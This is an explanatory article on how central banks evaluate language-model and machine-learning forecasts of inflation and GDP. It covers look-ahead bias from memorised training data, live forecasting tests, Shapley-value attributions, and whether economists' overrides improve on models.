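An experiment at the Czech National Bank shows the difficulty of judging a language model's forecasting record. In *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, published in February 2025, the bank's economists told OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2 to assume they were in a given quarter, with no later information, and to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead. They did this for every quarter from the start of 2019 to the third quarter of 2024, but could score only the forecasts made up to the third quarter of 2023. The table gives the root mean squared errors in percentage points.

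| Period forecast | Quarters | o1 | Grok 2 | Market analysts | Bank's core model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable inflation, 2020 Q1–2021 Q1 | 5 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| High inflation, 2021 Q2–2023 Q1 | 8 | 7.94 | 9.05 | 9.99 | 8.41 |
| Return to target, 2023 Q2–2024 Q3 | 6 | 1.81 | 3.45 | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| All | 19 | 5.28 | 6.19 | 6.63 | 5.48 |

o1 came first overall, but the eight quarters of high inflation account for 95% of its squared error, so the ranking depends almost entirely on them. In both of the other periods the bank's core model was more accurate than o1.

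The comparison is also unfair because the analysts and the core model made their forecasts before the surge, whereas o1 and Grok 2 came out in 2024, after it had ended. The bank's economists noted that o1 signalled rising inflation earlier than the analysts did, and concluded that language models were "particularly effective at capturing trend shifts". But a model with a vague memory that Czech inflation went very high would produce the same pattern, predicting further rises in 2021 while getting their size badly wrong. The prompt also contained no data, so the model had to recall mid-2021 inflation from its training text, which also covered 2022.

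The economists considered whether Grok 2 had drawn on the analysts' forecasts, and took the differences between the two as a sign that it might not have. Because they didn't test whether the models recalled the inflation figures themselves, their test on 2019 to 2024 can't show whether either model can forecast. Still, o1 missed by almost eight points during the surge even though it may have been able to recall the figures, which supports the bank's more cautious conclusion that AI can't yet replace its existing methods. The bank's spokeswoman told Lead Stories that any future AI forecast would be one input among many, so the experiment counts as research. If the bank had recorded a new year-ahead forecast every quarter since the post appeared, it could have scored three of them by now.

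The Czech economists borrowed their method from *Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2023), which found that Google's PaLM model beat a survey of American professional forecasters in most years from 2019 to 2023. The paper's revised abstract calls those forecasts "in-sample", meaning that they cover a period included in the model's training data.

### Why telling the model to ignore the future doesn't work

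Telling a model to ignore events after a given date changes its prompt but not its weights, the numbers set in training, which already reflect those events. The model has no separate store of dated facts that could be switched off. Such instructions seem to work for some tasks, but not reliably for economic forecasting.

In an example from *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026), a prompt told Kimi-K2, a Chinese language model, to use no knowledge from after May 2002 except a few figures for spring 2005, and to forecast the US interest rate for 15 May 2006. The model answered 5.0%, the actual rate that day. It explained that a quarter-point rise at each of eight meetings would take the rate from 3% to 5%, and cited only evidence from before 2002. The explanation was quite sensible, but nobody could tell from it whether the model had worked out the number or recalled it.

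Eliseev and Seleznev, who work at the Bank of Russia, test whether a model follows an instruction to ignore what it knows about events after a set date. They send it the same economic figures with the true date and with a date far beyond the model's release, and compare many answers to each. If the model follows the instruction, the date should make no difference. A second version moves the knowledge limit up to the true forecast date. This version can also detect whether a model benefits from background on policy debates and public mood, which it has for periods covered by its training text but won't have for the months after its release. None of the models they tried passed either test. Failing is a good reason to disregard a model's backtest, though passing wouldn't prove the backtest sound.

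In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much a backtest can overstate a model's accuracy. They asked GPT-4 Turbo for the current month's US inflation rate, using the same prompt for past dates and then live, every hour from May 2024 to June 2025. They compared its answers with the Cleveland Fed's inflation nowcast.

| Period | GPT-4 Turbo: error | Cleveland Fed: error | GPT-4 Turbo: wrong direction | Cleveland Fed: wrong direction |
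|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, January 2019–April 2023 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 24% | 18% |
| Backtest, May 2023–April 2024 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 67% | 8% |
| Live, May 2024–June 2025 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 54% | 15% |

Errors are root mean squared errors in percentage points. Inflation was calmer in the live period, so GPT-4 Turbo's errors should be compared with the Cleveland Fed's for the same period. Its error was 1.5 times the Cleveland Fed's in the first period, 3.6 times in the second and 2.7 times in the third. The ratio rises sharply at April 2023, which OpenAI gave as the end of the model's training data when it announced the model.

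GPT-4 Turbo's inflation forecasts for May 2022 show it recalling a published figure. When prompted to forecast inflation a year ahead as if it were May 2021, the model answered 8.6% in 17.5% of its responses. That was the headline figure newspapers later reported for May 2022, though inflation hadn't exceeded 5% in the ten years before May 2021.

This doesn't show that language models can't nowcast, because GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access and so was estimating current inflation in the live period without current data. When Alam and colleagues added ten Bing search results to the prompt, the forecasts moved more but weren't necessarily more accurate.

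A language model can be backtested using only dates after its training data end, but the cutoff can be hard to establish. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 Turbo first gave a cutoff of April 2023 and later changed it to December 2023.

### Estimating what a model remembers

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, offer a way to check a backtest without retraining the model. They give the model only a company's name and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day or whether the answer is unknown. The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how likely the model is to have learned the outcome, though it may also reflect misplaced confidence. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares rose by as much as 318% after news of a government loan, Llama-3.3-70B gave "up" a probability of 0.9999.

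They then check whether the model's forecasts from news headlines are more accurate where this probability, *P*, is higher:

*outcome = a + b × forecast + c × P + d × (forecast × P)*

A clearly positive *d* means that accuracy rises with the likelihood of recall. In the stock test, a one-step improvement in the model's reading of a headline predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. That effect was 0.067 points larger, or about a third, when *P* was one standard deviation higher. In 2024, after the end of the model's training data, *P* fell almost to zero and the extra accuracy disappeared. A second test, which used company earnings calls to predict investment, gave a similar but weaker result.

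The method would be hard for central banks to apply to GDP. Gao and colleagues had data on many companies and trading days, whereas a GDP nowcaster gets four outcomes a year. A positive *d* is evidence of a problem, but failing to find one in a small sample wouldn't rule the problem out.

### Removing the memory

The cleanest way to keep later information out of a backtest is to train the model only on text from before the forecast date. Researchers have built several families of such models, including ChronoGPT, which has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024, trained on text up to 31 December of that year. These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones because retraining a large model for every date would cost too much. A clean backtest of ChronoGPT is therefore weak evidence of how well a model hundreds of times its size would forecast, and a central bank would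 want to use the larger model.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, keep the large model and correct its output instead. They train one small model on the material to forget and another on material to keep. At each word, they adjust the large model's probabilities by the ratio between the small ones:

*adjusted probability ∝ large model × (keep model / forget model)^α*

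where *α* sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives 8.6% inflation a probability of 0.6 and 2.5% inflation a probability of 0.4. If the "keep" model considers the first answer a tenth as likely as the "forget" model does, and they agree on the second, then with *α* = 1 the weights become 0.06 and 0.40. After rescaling, the probability of the remembered answer falls from 60% to 13%.

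The correction greatly reduced a model's recall of company mergers, with almost no loss on a general knowledge test. It can go wrong when the small models and the large one use different answer formats, and Merchant and Levy didn't test it on economic statistics. Inflation would probably be harder to suppress than mergers, because even without the figure itself, the model could still infer a surge from what it retained about energy prices or interest rate rises.

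### How much does memory help a nowcast?

Many text-derived indicators use central bank text. In *Reading or Remembering?* (November 2026), Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar collected 429 statements and sets of minutes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, dated 2000 to 2026. They compared seven openly available models from 2024 with models trained only up to a fixed date.

The first test was of memory alone. Given only the date of a quarter, each model had to say whether the first published figure for US growth was above 2%. Its score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, which is 0.5 for pure guessing. A version of ChronoGPT trained on data up to 2011 scored 0.60 on quarters from 2012 onwards, whose growth figures it couldn't have known. General associations with dates and eras can evidently raise a score that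 far, so a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that a model remembers the figures.

The seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six clearly beat a "gated" ChronoGPT, which scored 0.48 and answers each question with a version trained only on text up to the end of an earlier year. The modern models had memorized which years had strong growth, though the data couldn't show whether they had memorized individual quarters. After correction for the seven comparisons, none clearly beat the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose training text runs past nearly all the outcomes.

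Next they put each model's reading of the latest Fed document into a GDP nowcast, using data vintages for 150 monthly forecast dates from 2012 to 2024. Readings from models that could have known the outcomes produced root mean squared errors ranging from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than those from the gated ChronoGPT's readings. The test could reliably detect only reductions of about 9 to 13% or more, so memory may have improved accuracy by a few percent without being detected. By comparison, the Czech inflation forest's entire advantage over its rivals was 5 to 8% at most horizons.

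The nowcast was also a poor place to look for an improvement, because without text its GDP error was 1.91 points at an annual rate, no better than the 1.89 from predicting the average of past growth. Still, Arunkumar and colleagues usefully point out that a bank that swaps a suspect model for a clean one and sees no change in accuracy has learned very little. They recommend testing directly whether the model has memorized the answers, by comparing it with models whose training data can't contain them.

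They also found that a vendor's stated end date for training data can be later than the actual one. The last Fed document they could trace in the searchable training text of OLMo-2 dates from November 2022, a year before the model's official cutoff.

### Sixteen indicators, hour by hour

Recording a forecast before the figure is released removes the need for any of these corrections. Zhao and colleagues did this in LiveMacroEval, their hourly test of language models with web search on sixteen US indicators. The first round covered figures released between December 2025 and early May 2026. It compared GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 with a simple time-series model, nowcasts from five regional Feds, and the median of a Bloomberg survey of economists. The regional Fed nowcasts cover only GDP, consumer prices and unemployment.

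Results varied a good deal by indicator. The table compares errors with the survey's for the February and March 2026 figures.

| Indicator | Language models against the survey |
|---|---|
| GDP, durable goods orders | None materially better |
| Industrial production, manufacturing survey | Claude and Qwen3 level or slightly better in the last days |
| Consumer prices (CPI), PCE price index, real consumer spending, retail sales | None better |
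| Producer prices, services survey, payrolls | All better by the release |
| Unemployment rate | Only Claude and GPT-5 better |
| Housing starts, building permits, new and existing home sales | Usually better near the release, Claude most consistently |

The models did worst on the PCE price index, which matters most to a rate-setter because it is the inflation measure that the Fed targets. In simulated betting on a prediction market, the Cleveland Fed and the survey also beat all four models on consumer prices. On GDP, three of the four beat the Atlanta Fed's nowcast, but the New York Fed's did better still. These results rest on very few outcomes. GPT-5 placed 1,423 hourly bets on GDP in the March window, and a single published figure settled all of them.

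To combine the sixteen indicators, Zhao and colleagues scored each model on how well it predicted market reactions. They estimated how past surprises in each indicator had moved US share prices in the minutes around its release. They used each model's departure from the survey to predict the price move, and compared the prediction with the actual move. A model that always agrees with the survey scores zero, and one that predicts the price moves perfectly scores one. GPT-5 scored +0.004, a tie with the survey. Claude and the larger Qwen3 scored about −0.03, the smaller Qwen3 −0.122 and the time-series model −0.118. The average language model beat the survey on only four indicators. Consumer prices, retail sales and the PCE price index accounted for 87% of its overall shortfall.

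The score weights errors by market reaction because a plain sum of squared errors would mostly measure housing and payroll counts. These run to hundreds or thousands of units and would make up more than 99.99% of the total. But weighting by market reaction suits an investor better than a central bank. Consumer prices and one manufacturing survey carry 61% of the weight, and the unemployment rate carries less than 1%. Share prices also move for other reasons, so a model that predicted a figure exactly could lose points because the market happened to move the other way. The published confidence intervals mostly cover uncertainty about past market reactions and leave out the luck of which few months the test covered. A central bank choosing an inflation nowcast should ignore the combined score and look at the errors on inflation.

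Because the models could search the web, they might have copied published forecasts. Zhao and colleagues looked for this in three ways:

- A model's last nowcast typically differed from the survey by 0.42 of a normal surprise, and the gap didn't close as the release approached.
- Day-to-day changes in the models' nowcasts were almost unrelated to changes in the survey or the Fed nowcasts.
- GPT-5's largest revisions didn't cluster around the times when the Feds updated theirs.

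This is good evidence against simple copying. It doesn't rule out that a model started with a published forecast and adjusted it, and about 5% of GPT-5's citations were to two financial sites that carry such forecasts.

GPT-5's written reasons can also use the wrong method. In one, it applied a growth rate of 1.3% to first-quarter GDP of $24,066 billion and got $24,379 billion for the second quarter. But 1.3% was an annual rate, so the result should have been about $24,144 billion. It then cut its figure "modestly" to $24,050 billion, which implies that the economy shrank. Zhao and colleagues recomputed 652 of GPT-5's calculations and found that 93.4% were arithmetically correct. This calculation would pass that check because the multiplication is right, even though the method is wrong.

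### The record belongs to an old model

All four models date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones. Eliseev and Seleznev note that models more than two months old rarely appear in the top ten of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking. A quarterly live test produces no more than one result in two months, so a bank will probably want to use a different model before it has enough results to judge the first.

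A model's forecasting record also depends on how the bank sets it up. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three ways. It scored −0.080 on its own and −0.055 with a financial analysis add-on. A team of agents, in which one researched and another checked the work, scored +0.020. Part of the team's gain came from nowcasts that stayed much closer to the survey. The team also got the direction of the surprise right 54% of the time, against 38% for the model on its own. Changing the set-up therefore starts a new test, as changing the model does, unless the bank fixes in advance a rule for choosing and updating models and keeps a live record of the whole procedure.

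LiveMacroEval is still running, and adding the newer models to it would be the most direct way to find out whether they now predict consumer prices as accurately as the Cleveland Fed.

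## Can anyone explain why the model changed its estimate?

When an inflation estimate rises from 2.0% to 2.8% between two meetings, a rate-setting committee will ask which data moved it, whether the reason makes economic sense, and whether that reason would still hold if the committee changed interest rates. A good forecasting record doesn't answer these questions. A conventional nowcast can show exactly which data moved the estimate. For machine learning models, economists usually calculate Shapley values, which divide an estimate among its inputs so that the parts add up. But the parts can change a great deal when the model's design changes or another year of data is added, and they don't show what a change in policy would do.

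### What a conventional nowcast can list

A linear nowcast changes by the sum of each surprise times its weight, so anyone can redo the calculation. In an April 2019 report, the New York Fed listed a 0.211% rise in January retail sales, against a prediction of 0.469%. With a weight of 0.198, this surprise lowered the growth nowcast by 0.05 percentage points. Such a list also shows which news has little effect. According to the New York Fed's *Just Released* (2016), employers added 30,400 more jobs in March 2016 than the model had predicted, which raised the nowcast by 0.003 points.

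The nowcast can also change without news, because the quarterly re-estimation changes the model's weights. Almuzara and colleagues found that parameter changes accounted for 6.3% of the nowcast's movement in 2017 to 2019 and 19.0% in 2021 and 2022. In their reconstruction of 2020, the nowcast for the third quarter reached 51.0% on 2 July, and the July re-estimation then cut it to 27.0%. No data release caused that 24-point drop. Even an exact list does not guarantee that the estimate is right, as the New York Fed's economists knew when Hurricane Harvey distorted their nowcast in 2017.

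### How Shapley values divide a forecast

A forest or a neural network has no fixed weights to list, because the effect of one input depends on the others. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a solution in 1953 for a different problem, sharing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Here the inputs are the players and the forecast is the winnings. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

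*φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]*

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *|S|* is the number of inputs in *S*. *v(S)* is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have today's values and the rest have reference values, such as their historical medians. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the forecast from adding input *i*, over every order in which the inputs could be added.

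An invented inflation model with two inputs shows how this works.

| Inputs at today's values | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0% |
| Wages only | 2.3% |
| Selling price expectations only | 2.2% |
| Both | 2.8% |

Wages alone add 0.3 points and expectations alone add 0.2, but together they add 0.8. The extra 0.3 is an interaction, perhaps because firms pass on higher wages more fully when they already plan to raise prices. Wages add 0.3 if they are changed first, and 0.6 if they are changed last, when the estimate rises from 2.2 to 2.8. Their Shapley value is the average, 0.45. Expectations add 0.2 or 0.5, which averages 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, the whole rise. The Shapley method splits the interaction equally by rule, so the equal split is not a finding about wages or prices.

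To explain why a forecast changed between two runs, economists can use the earlier run's inputs as the reference values. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (Mei and Lin, 2026) describes this for the loss forecasts that American banks prepare. Analysts often replace the old inputs one at a time and note the change at each step. These changes always add up to the total difference, but an input's share can depend on the order of replacement. In the example, wages would get either 0.3 or 0.6. Shapley values remove the need to choose an order. Mei and Lin also count a new version of the model or a judgemental adjustment as an input, so re-estimation would get its own line in the breakdown.

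The method needs a model run for every combination of inputs. Nine inputs require 512 runs, and the 60 indicators in the ECB's inflation forest would require more than a billion billion. Economists therefore sample the combinations or group the inputs. The choice of groups can change the split, so Mei and Lin advise choosing them before anyone sees the results. Some combinations may also be meaningless, such as a new model version with old data that it can't read.

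### What the banks' breakdowns show

Arce and colleagues attributed the ECB's 2025 revisions for core inflation to wages and selling price expectations, but they didn't give the size of either contribution or name the method, so readers can't check that the parts add up. It is also unclear whether "our projections" means the forest's forecasts or the staff projection, which includes judgement that a breakdown of the forest can't explain.

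Blaha and colleagues published more detail on the Czech inflation forest. They estimated Shapley values for the 95th percentile of inflation six months ahead, their measure of the risk of high inflation. During the surge, surveys of inflation expectations became the largest contributor, and energy and commodity prices contributed modestly. Yet when they divided the same risk by type of consumer price, fuel contributed most in some periods. The two breakdowns imply different responses from a rate-setter, because a central bank can't control fuel prices but may need to raise rates if people start to expect high inflation.

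Blaha and colleagues suggest that the expectations surveys already contained the news about energy. They warn that similar variables may "steal each other's contribution", so they report six groups instead of 72 single indicators, but grouping doesn't help when the similar variables are in different groups. Their charts also show shares of absolute values, which hide the direction of each effect. If one group adds 0.5 points and another subtracts 0.3, the charts show shares of 62.5% and 37.5%, but not that the second group lowered the forecast.

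The ECB published its most ambitious attempt in November 2026 as a research paper that doesn't represent the bank's views. Montes-Galdón (2026), in *Deep-π*, estimated US trend inflation, the persistent part of inflation, from 122 indicators. Each month,

*trend = 0.995 × last month's trend + 0.005 × signal*

where a neural network computes the signal from the indicators. Most models of trend inflation attribute its movements to unexplained shocks. Here the movements come from the data, apart from a small part that reflects the trend's estimated starting value, whose influence fades over time. Montes-Galdón put the indicators into nine groups and ran the network on all 512 combinations, so the Shapley values are exact.

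Montes-Galdón estimated the trend in two ways, fitting the "current" trend to each month's own inflation and the "forward-looking" trend to inflation over the following twelve months. Employment indicators contributed 41 to 52% of the current trend's rise after January 2019. Energy, commodity and other prices contributed little to either trend. In early 2021, professional forecasters expected inflation of about 2% over the next year. The model forecast close to 4%, and actual inflation was 7.3%.

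The cause of the rise in the forward-looking trend depended on the network's design. One network uses only the current month's indicators, while the other uses a weighted average of recent months. The table breaks down the rise from January 2019 to the peak in March 2021, in percentage points.

| Group | Current-month network | Averaging network |
|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 1.95 | 0.66 |
| Employment | 1.73 | 0.81 |
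| Money and credit | 0.66 | 2.78 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 0.78 | 1.30 |
| Everything else | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| Total | 4.91 | 5.56 |

Money and credit surged for a few months in the spring of 2020, and the averaging network kept that surge in its inputs for longer than the current-month network did. A committee could therefore cite exact figures to blame either the recovery or the monetary expansion. Forecast accuracy didn't settle which explanation was right, because neither network was significantly more accurate at the 5% level. In a simpler pair of models, which assumed a constant typical size for inflation surprises, the averaging network's errors over the next year were 5% larger, which was statistically significant. But in that pair the current-month network attributed 1.76 points to money and credit instead of 0.66. Montes-Galdón treats the disagreement as uncertainty about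 the model.

### Why the split is partly arbitrary

Economic indicators tend to move together, and the data then contain little information about which one accounts for a prediction. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) gives the extreme case of identical inputs, where each one's Shapley value shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows. A bank with ten nearly identical business surveys might therefore conclude that none of them matters. *Macroeconomic Predictions using Payments Data and Machine Learning* (2022) doesn't consider such overlap much of a concern for its own models, but the Czech results suggest that it can be.

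Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, measure how much the credit given to each input could vary. They count a split as stable if no group of inputs gets less than it could account for alone. Suppose a linear model has two equally strong inputs with a correlation of 0.8. Each alone produces 1 unit of variance in the predictions, and together they produce 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. The Shapley value gives each input half. But the extra 1.6 units come from the two moving together, so any share from 1/3.6 to 2.6/3.6, or 28% to 72%, is stable. Without the correlation, the only stable share is 50%. They tested the method on phone prices and retail orders, and a central bank could report such ranges for a nowcast.

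Montes-Galdón's checks provide some evidence on economic data. Each estimate averages five networks that differ in their random starting values. In one version of the current trend, employment's contribution ranged from 1.59 to 3.90 points across the five. When Montes-Galdón merged employment with money and credit, their combined contribution ranged from 3.73 to 4.73 points, so much of the variation came from how the networks split the contribution between the two groups. But employment was the largest contributor to the current trend in every version, and changing the reference values moved no contribution by more than 0.52 points.

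A linear model with readable weights doesn't avoid the problem. In a linear version of the forward-looking trend, housing subtracted 3.68 points from the rise, which larger positive contributions offset. In the corresponding neural network, housing subtracted 0.41 points.

### A plausible reason for a wrong forecast

The paper's most worrying result comes from repeating the estimation every month, using only data up to that month. In June 2022, the current-month network put the forward-looking trend 8.56 points above its January 2019 level, and employment accounted for 5.55 of those points. In the averaging network, employment accounted for 5.03 of 8.91 points. Employment was therefore the main explanation in both networks, which made sense because many economists at the time thought the tight labour market was feeding inflation.

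Inflation then fell while the labour market stayed tight. When the networks were re-estimated with data to the end of 2025, they put employment's contribution for the same month, June 2022, at 1.66 and −0.27 points. Montes-Galdón used the same data vintage throughout, so revised statistics can't explain the difference. The link between jobs and inflation turned out to be much weaker than the networks had estimated from 2021. Professional forecasters did far better than the model as inflation fell.

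In June 2022 the breakdown accurately described a network that modeled the economy poorly. This also limits what a committee can learn about its own policy. Between the peaks of the estimated trends and December 2025, interest and exchange rates pushed the estimates up by 0.2 to 2.9 points, mostly because the gap between market rates and the Fed's policy rate had narrowed. A committee that took this as cause and effect might conclude that raising rates had increased inflation.

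Montes-Galdón calls the contributions "merely statistical attributions". Relations in past data partly reflect how the central bank behaved at the time, so they can change when it behaves differently. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique. To judge the effect of a new policy, a committee needs a structural model, which sets out how firms and households respond to interest rates. Blaha and colleagues also want Shapley values to complement such models.

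### What the breakdown is still good for

Attributions can reveal errors that are hard to see from the estimate alone. If someone entered wage growth of 4.5% as 45%, the forecast might rise by only a few tenths of a point, which could pass for a normal response to new data, but the breakdown would show that wages caused nearly all of the rise. In June 2022, labour economists could have challenged the claim that employment accounted for more than half of the rise in the forecast. They might still have accepted it, but they would have known how much the forecast depended on that one relationship.

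A bank can make these challenges routine. Attolico recommends checking whether each input's contribution keeps a consistent direction and stays stable over time, but lists the stability of explanations over time as a question for future research. Economists can also resample the data in blocks of consecutive periods, refit the model and calculate a range for each contribution. That range is more useful to a committee than a second decimal place. If a contribution changes sign between reasonable versions of the model, a briefing shouldn't present it as the reason for a forecast.

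### Written reasons from language models

A language model can explain its estimate in prose that is easier to read than a table of Shapley values, but the reasons it gives may not match what determined the estimate. Reasons written before the answer may influence it, but the answer can also depend on things the text never mentions. For example, Kimi-K2 gave a sensible explanation for an interest rate that it may simply have memorized.

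Written reasons can still reveal mistakes. GPT-5 confused an annual growth rate with a quarterly one, and the mistake was visible because the model had set out its working. A bank can also test a stated reason by changing the input. If a model attributes a lower nowcast to weak retail sales, economists can run it again with a retail figure that matches expectations. If the nowcast stays just as low, retail sales probably weren't the reason.

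Shapley values also work for language models, because they require only the model's outputs. With four documents, there are 16 combinations to run. Answers vary between runs, so economists might average 20 runs for each combination, or 320 in total. The bank would have to supply the documents, since a model with web search could find the missing information elsewhere. Even then, the model may have memorised the outcome in training, and the Shapley values would divide among the documents only the difference they made to the estimate.

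## Do economists improve on the model when they overrule it?

Human review helps only if economists' changes to a model's estimates tend to make them more accurate, and the evidence that they do is mixed. During the pandemic, Bank of England economists estimated GDP growth far more accurately than their models did, but their unemployment rate forecasts were less accurate than a formula that only extrapolated past unemployment. Over longer horizons, official forecasts have mostly been about as accurate as good models. Much less is known about individual adjustments, because few banks check their accuracy afterwards.

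### What counts as judgement

*The ESCB forecasting models*, by Angelini, Darracq Pariès and colleagues, reports a 2024 survey of the ECB and 23 national central banks in the EU, none of which produced a purely model-based forecast. The usual way to overrule a model is to add a number to one of its equations. If the wage equation predicts growth of 3.1% and economists know that a large union has just agreed to a larger raise, they might add 0.4 points and run the rest of the model with 3.5%. They can also fix the path of a variable for several quarters and use the model to calculate the rest of the forecast.

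The ECB defines judgement as any departure from its core model, even when the reason for the departure is another model. If staff raised the inflation projection because the inflation forest predicted higher inflation, the change would count as expert judgement. Human review can therefore amount to an economist adjusting one model's projection to reflect another's.

The question is even harder for outsiders to answer. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* (2024) points out that researchers rarely have the mechanical forecast the economists started from, so they have to construct a stand-in and treat the difference between it and the economists' forecast as judgement.

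### Official forecasts against raw models

The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's published forecasts from 2015 to 2025 with what several models would have predicted from the data available at the time. One of these models is COMPASS, the theory-based model at the centre of the Bank's forecasting, run without adjustment. The table divides each model's root mean squared error by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank's forecast was more accurate.

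| Forecast | Raw model | Current quarter | One year ahead | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | COMPASS | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation | COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Wage growth | COMPASS | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment | Autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

The ratio of 2.8 for GDP is the best evidence here in favour of human judgement. The Bank's error for annual growth in the current quarter was 1.5 points, so the raw model's was about 4.2. The Bank credits its staff's judgement during the pandemic. The model's past data contained nothing like a government order closing the shops, but the economists could allow for one. However, the pandemic years account for most of the Bank's squared error, so the ratio is weak evidence about ordinary quarters.

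The unemployment result comes largely from the same years. The British government was paying the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them, and the Bank's forecasts assumed that this scheme would end on the announced date, but the government kept changing the date. An autoregression with no information about the scheme had about a third of the Bank's error for the current quarter. The Bank adds that its unemployment errors were relatively large in other periods too, and that it has overpredicted unemployment since 2015.

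The inflation row is weaker evidence for judgement than it looks. The Bank takes its forecasts for the first two quarters from dedicated statistical models of detailed price data, so the 3.1 mostly compares those models with COMPASS. At two and three years, the raw model was slightly more accurate than the official forecast. However, the raw model included improvements to its treatment of energy that the Bank made after the 2022 price surge, so its design benefits from hindsight even though its data are from the time.

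The choice of error measure can also make economists look worse than a model. The Bank publishes modes, the most likely outcomes, while forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected RMSE. Suppose growth will be 0.5% with a probability of 90% and −4.0% with a probability of 10%, so the mean is 0.05%. An economist who forecasts 0.5% will be exactly right nine times in ten, but has an expected RMSE of 1.42 points, against 1.35 for a model that forecasts 0.05%. The economist's mean absolute error is much lower, at 0.45 points against 0.81.

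Confusing means with modes can change how forecasts are judged. *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency* (2019) examined 192 forecasts of US growth one quarter ahead that Federal Reserve staff made between 1967 and 2015. The forecasts pass a test of whether the staff used their information well if they are treated as means, but fail it if they are treated as modes, which is how the staff typically describe them. A bank that wants to score overrides has to decide beforehand whether the model and the economists are both forecasting the mean or the mode.

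### Errors that lean one way for years

Judgement looks less useful at longer horizons, where there is little fresh information to add. An analysis cited in a BNP Paribas research note found that simple methods using only past inflation tended to beat Fed staff forecasts of core inflation beyond one year ahead from 1997 to 2008. Rusnák found that a factor model without judgement was about as accurate as the Czech central bank's official GDP forecasts up to six quarters ahead.

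Economists can also make the same mistake repeatedly when they adjust a model's forecast. ECB staff persistently overpredicted core inflation from 2013, and an ECB review lists judgement among the possible causes, alongside modelling errors and changes in how the economy works. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2024), in *The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000*, found rigidities in the staff projections, especially for core inflation, that might explain part of an occasional bias. These reviews can't separate the economists' share of the error from the models'. As a rough check, a bank can compare the number of upward and downward adjustments over a long period. One would expect them to be about equal, so if staff nearly always adjust upwards, either the model is faulty or they are adjusting out of habit.

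Some of the gain credited to economists may also be achievable with a simple rule. McAdam and Mestre, in *Is forecasting with large models informative?*, tested simple mechanical corrections to a large model of the euro area, and these alone changed its accuracy significantly. If a model's forecasts have been 0.3 points too low for several quarters and the error persists, a rule that adds 0.3 to the next forecast will look like good judgement. A fair test therefore compares economists with the model plus such a rule, which is harder to beat than the raw model in the Bank of England's table.

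### Following the model too readily, or dropping it too soon

Economists can accept an estimate that a little checking would have discredited, which psychologists call automation bias. They can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and lose faith in a good model after seeing it fail once. A bank can estimate the harm from each.

Suppose a model and a team of economists make errors of the same typical size, *σ*, neither biased, with a correlation of *ρ* between them. The average of their two forecasts has a typical error of

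*σ × √[(1 + ρ) / 2]*

If the two forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of the forecasts is 13% more accurate than either alone. The gain falls to 5% at a correlation of 0.8, and to zero if the errors are identical. So economists who are no better than the model can still improve the forecast, as long as they go wrong in different quarters. If they see the model's estimate first and stay close to it, the correlation rises and most of the benefit disappears. The Czech result, 0.22 points for the forest and 0.21 for the economists, doesn't show whether the economists are redundant, because that depends on whether they and the forest missed in the same quarters. Having the economists write down a figure before they see the forest's would protect their independence and take almost no effort.

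Algorithm aversion can lead a committee to discard a good model. A sound model with independent, normally distributed errors will miss by more than two standard deviations in about 4.6% of quarters. A committee that drops a model after its first such miss would therefore have a 43% chance (1 − 0.954¹²) of discarding a sound one within three years. One miss can justify setting a model aside if its cause is known and will recur. When inflation rises above everything in a random forest's training data, for example, economists should stop relying on the model until they have retrained it, even if its average accuracy has been good.

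Forecasters are exposed to both mistakes because they, too, mostly choose their models by judgement. *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions* reports that choosing by judgement is much more common than automatic selection, and that an experiment by Önkal and colleagues confirmed this. For central banks, the live Czech comparison is about the closest available evidence to an experiment. It measures what economists added to a whole set of models, but not how they would react to a faulty estimate. A bank could test that by slipping a wrong figure into a rehearsal and counting how many economists question the result.

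### Should the judge remain human?

Michl said in his Kyoto lecture that "the judge remains human," according to EconoTimes, but also that he expects the machine alone to beat the economists soon. Both statements can be true if the judge's job is something other than producing the most accurate number.

Michl has described a case of that kind from 2022, when the Czech central bank's board decided not to trust projections from its main model, which was theory-based. Michl told an audience at MIT that Czech companies had begun borrowing in euros because koruna interest rates were so much higher, and that the model did not include this shift. The bank's own rates therefore had less effect on those companies. The board kept rates at 7% and pressed for a stronger currency, although in the model the koruna would strengthen only if rates rose further. This is a good reason for an override because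 it is specific and anyone can check it against lending figures. Scoring the override would also require the size of the correction and the forecast as it stood on the day.

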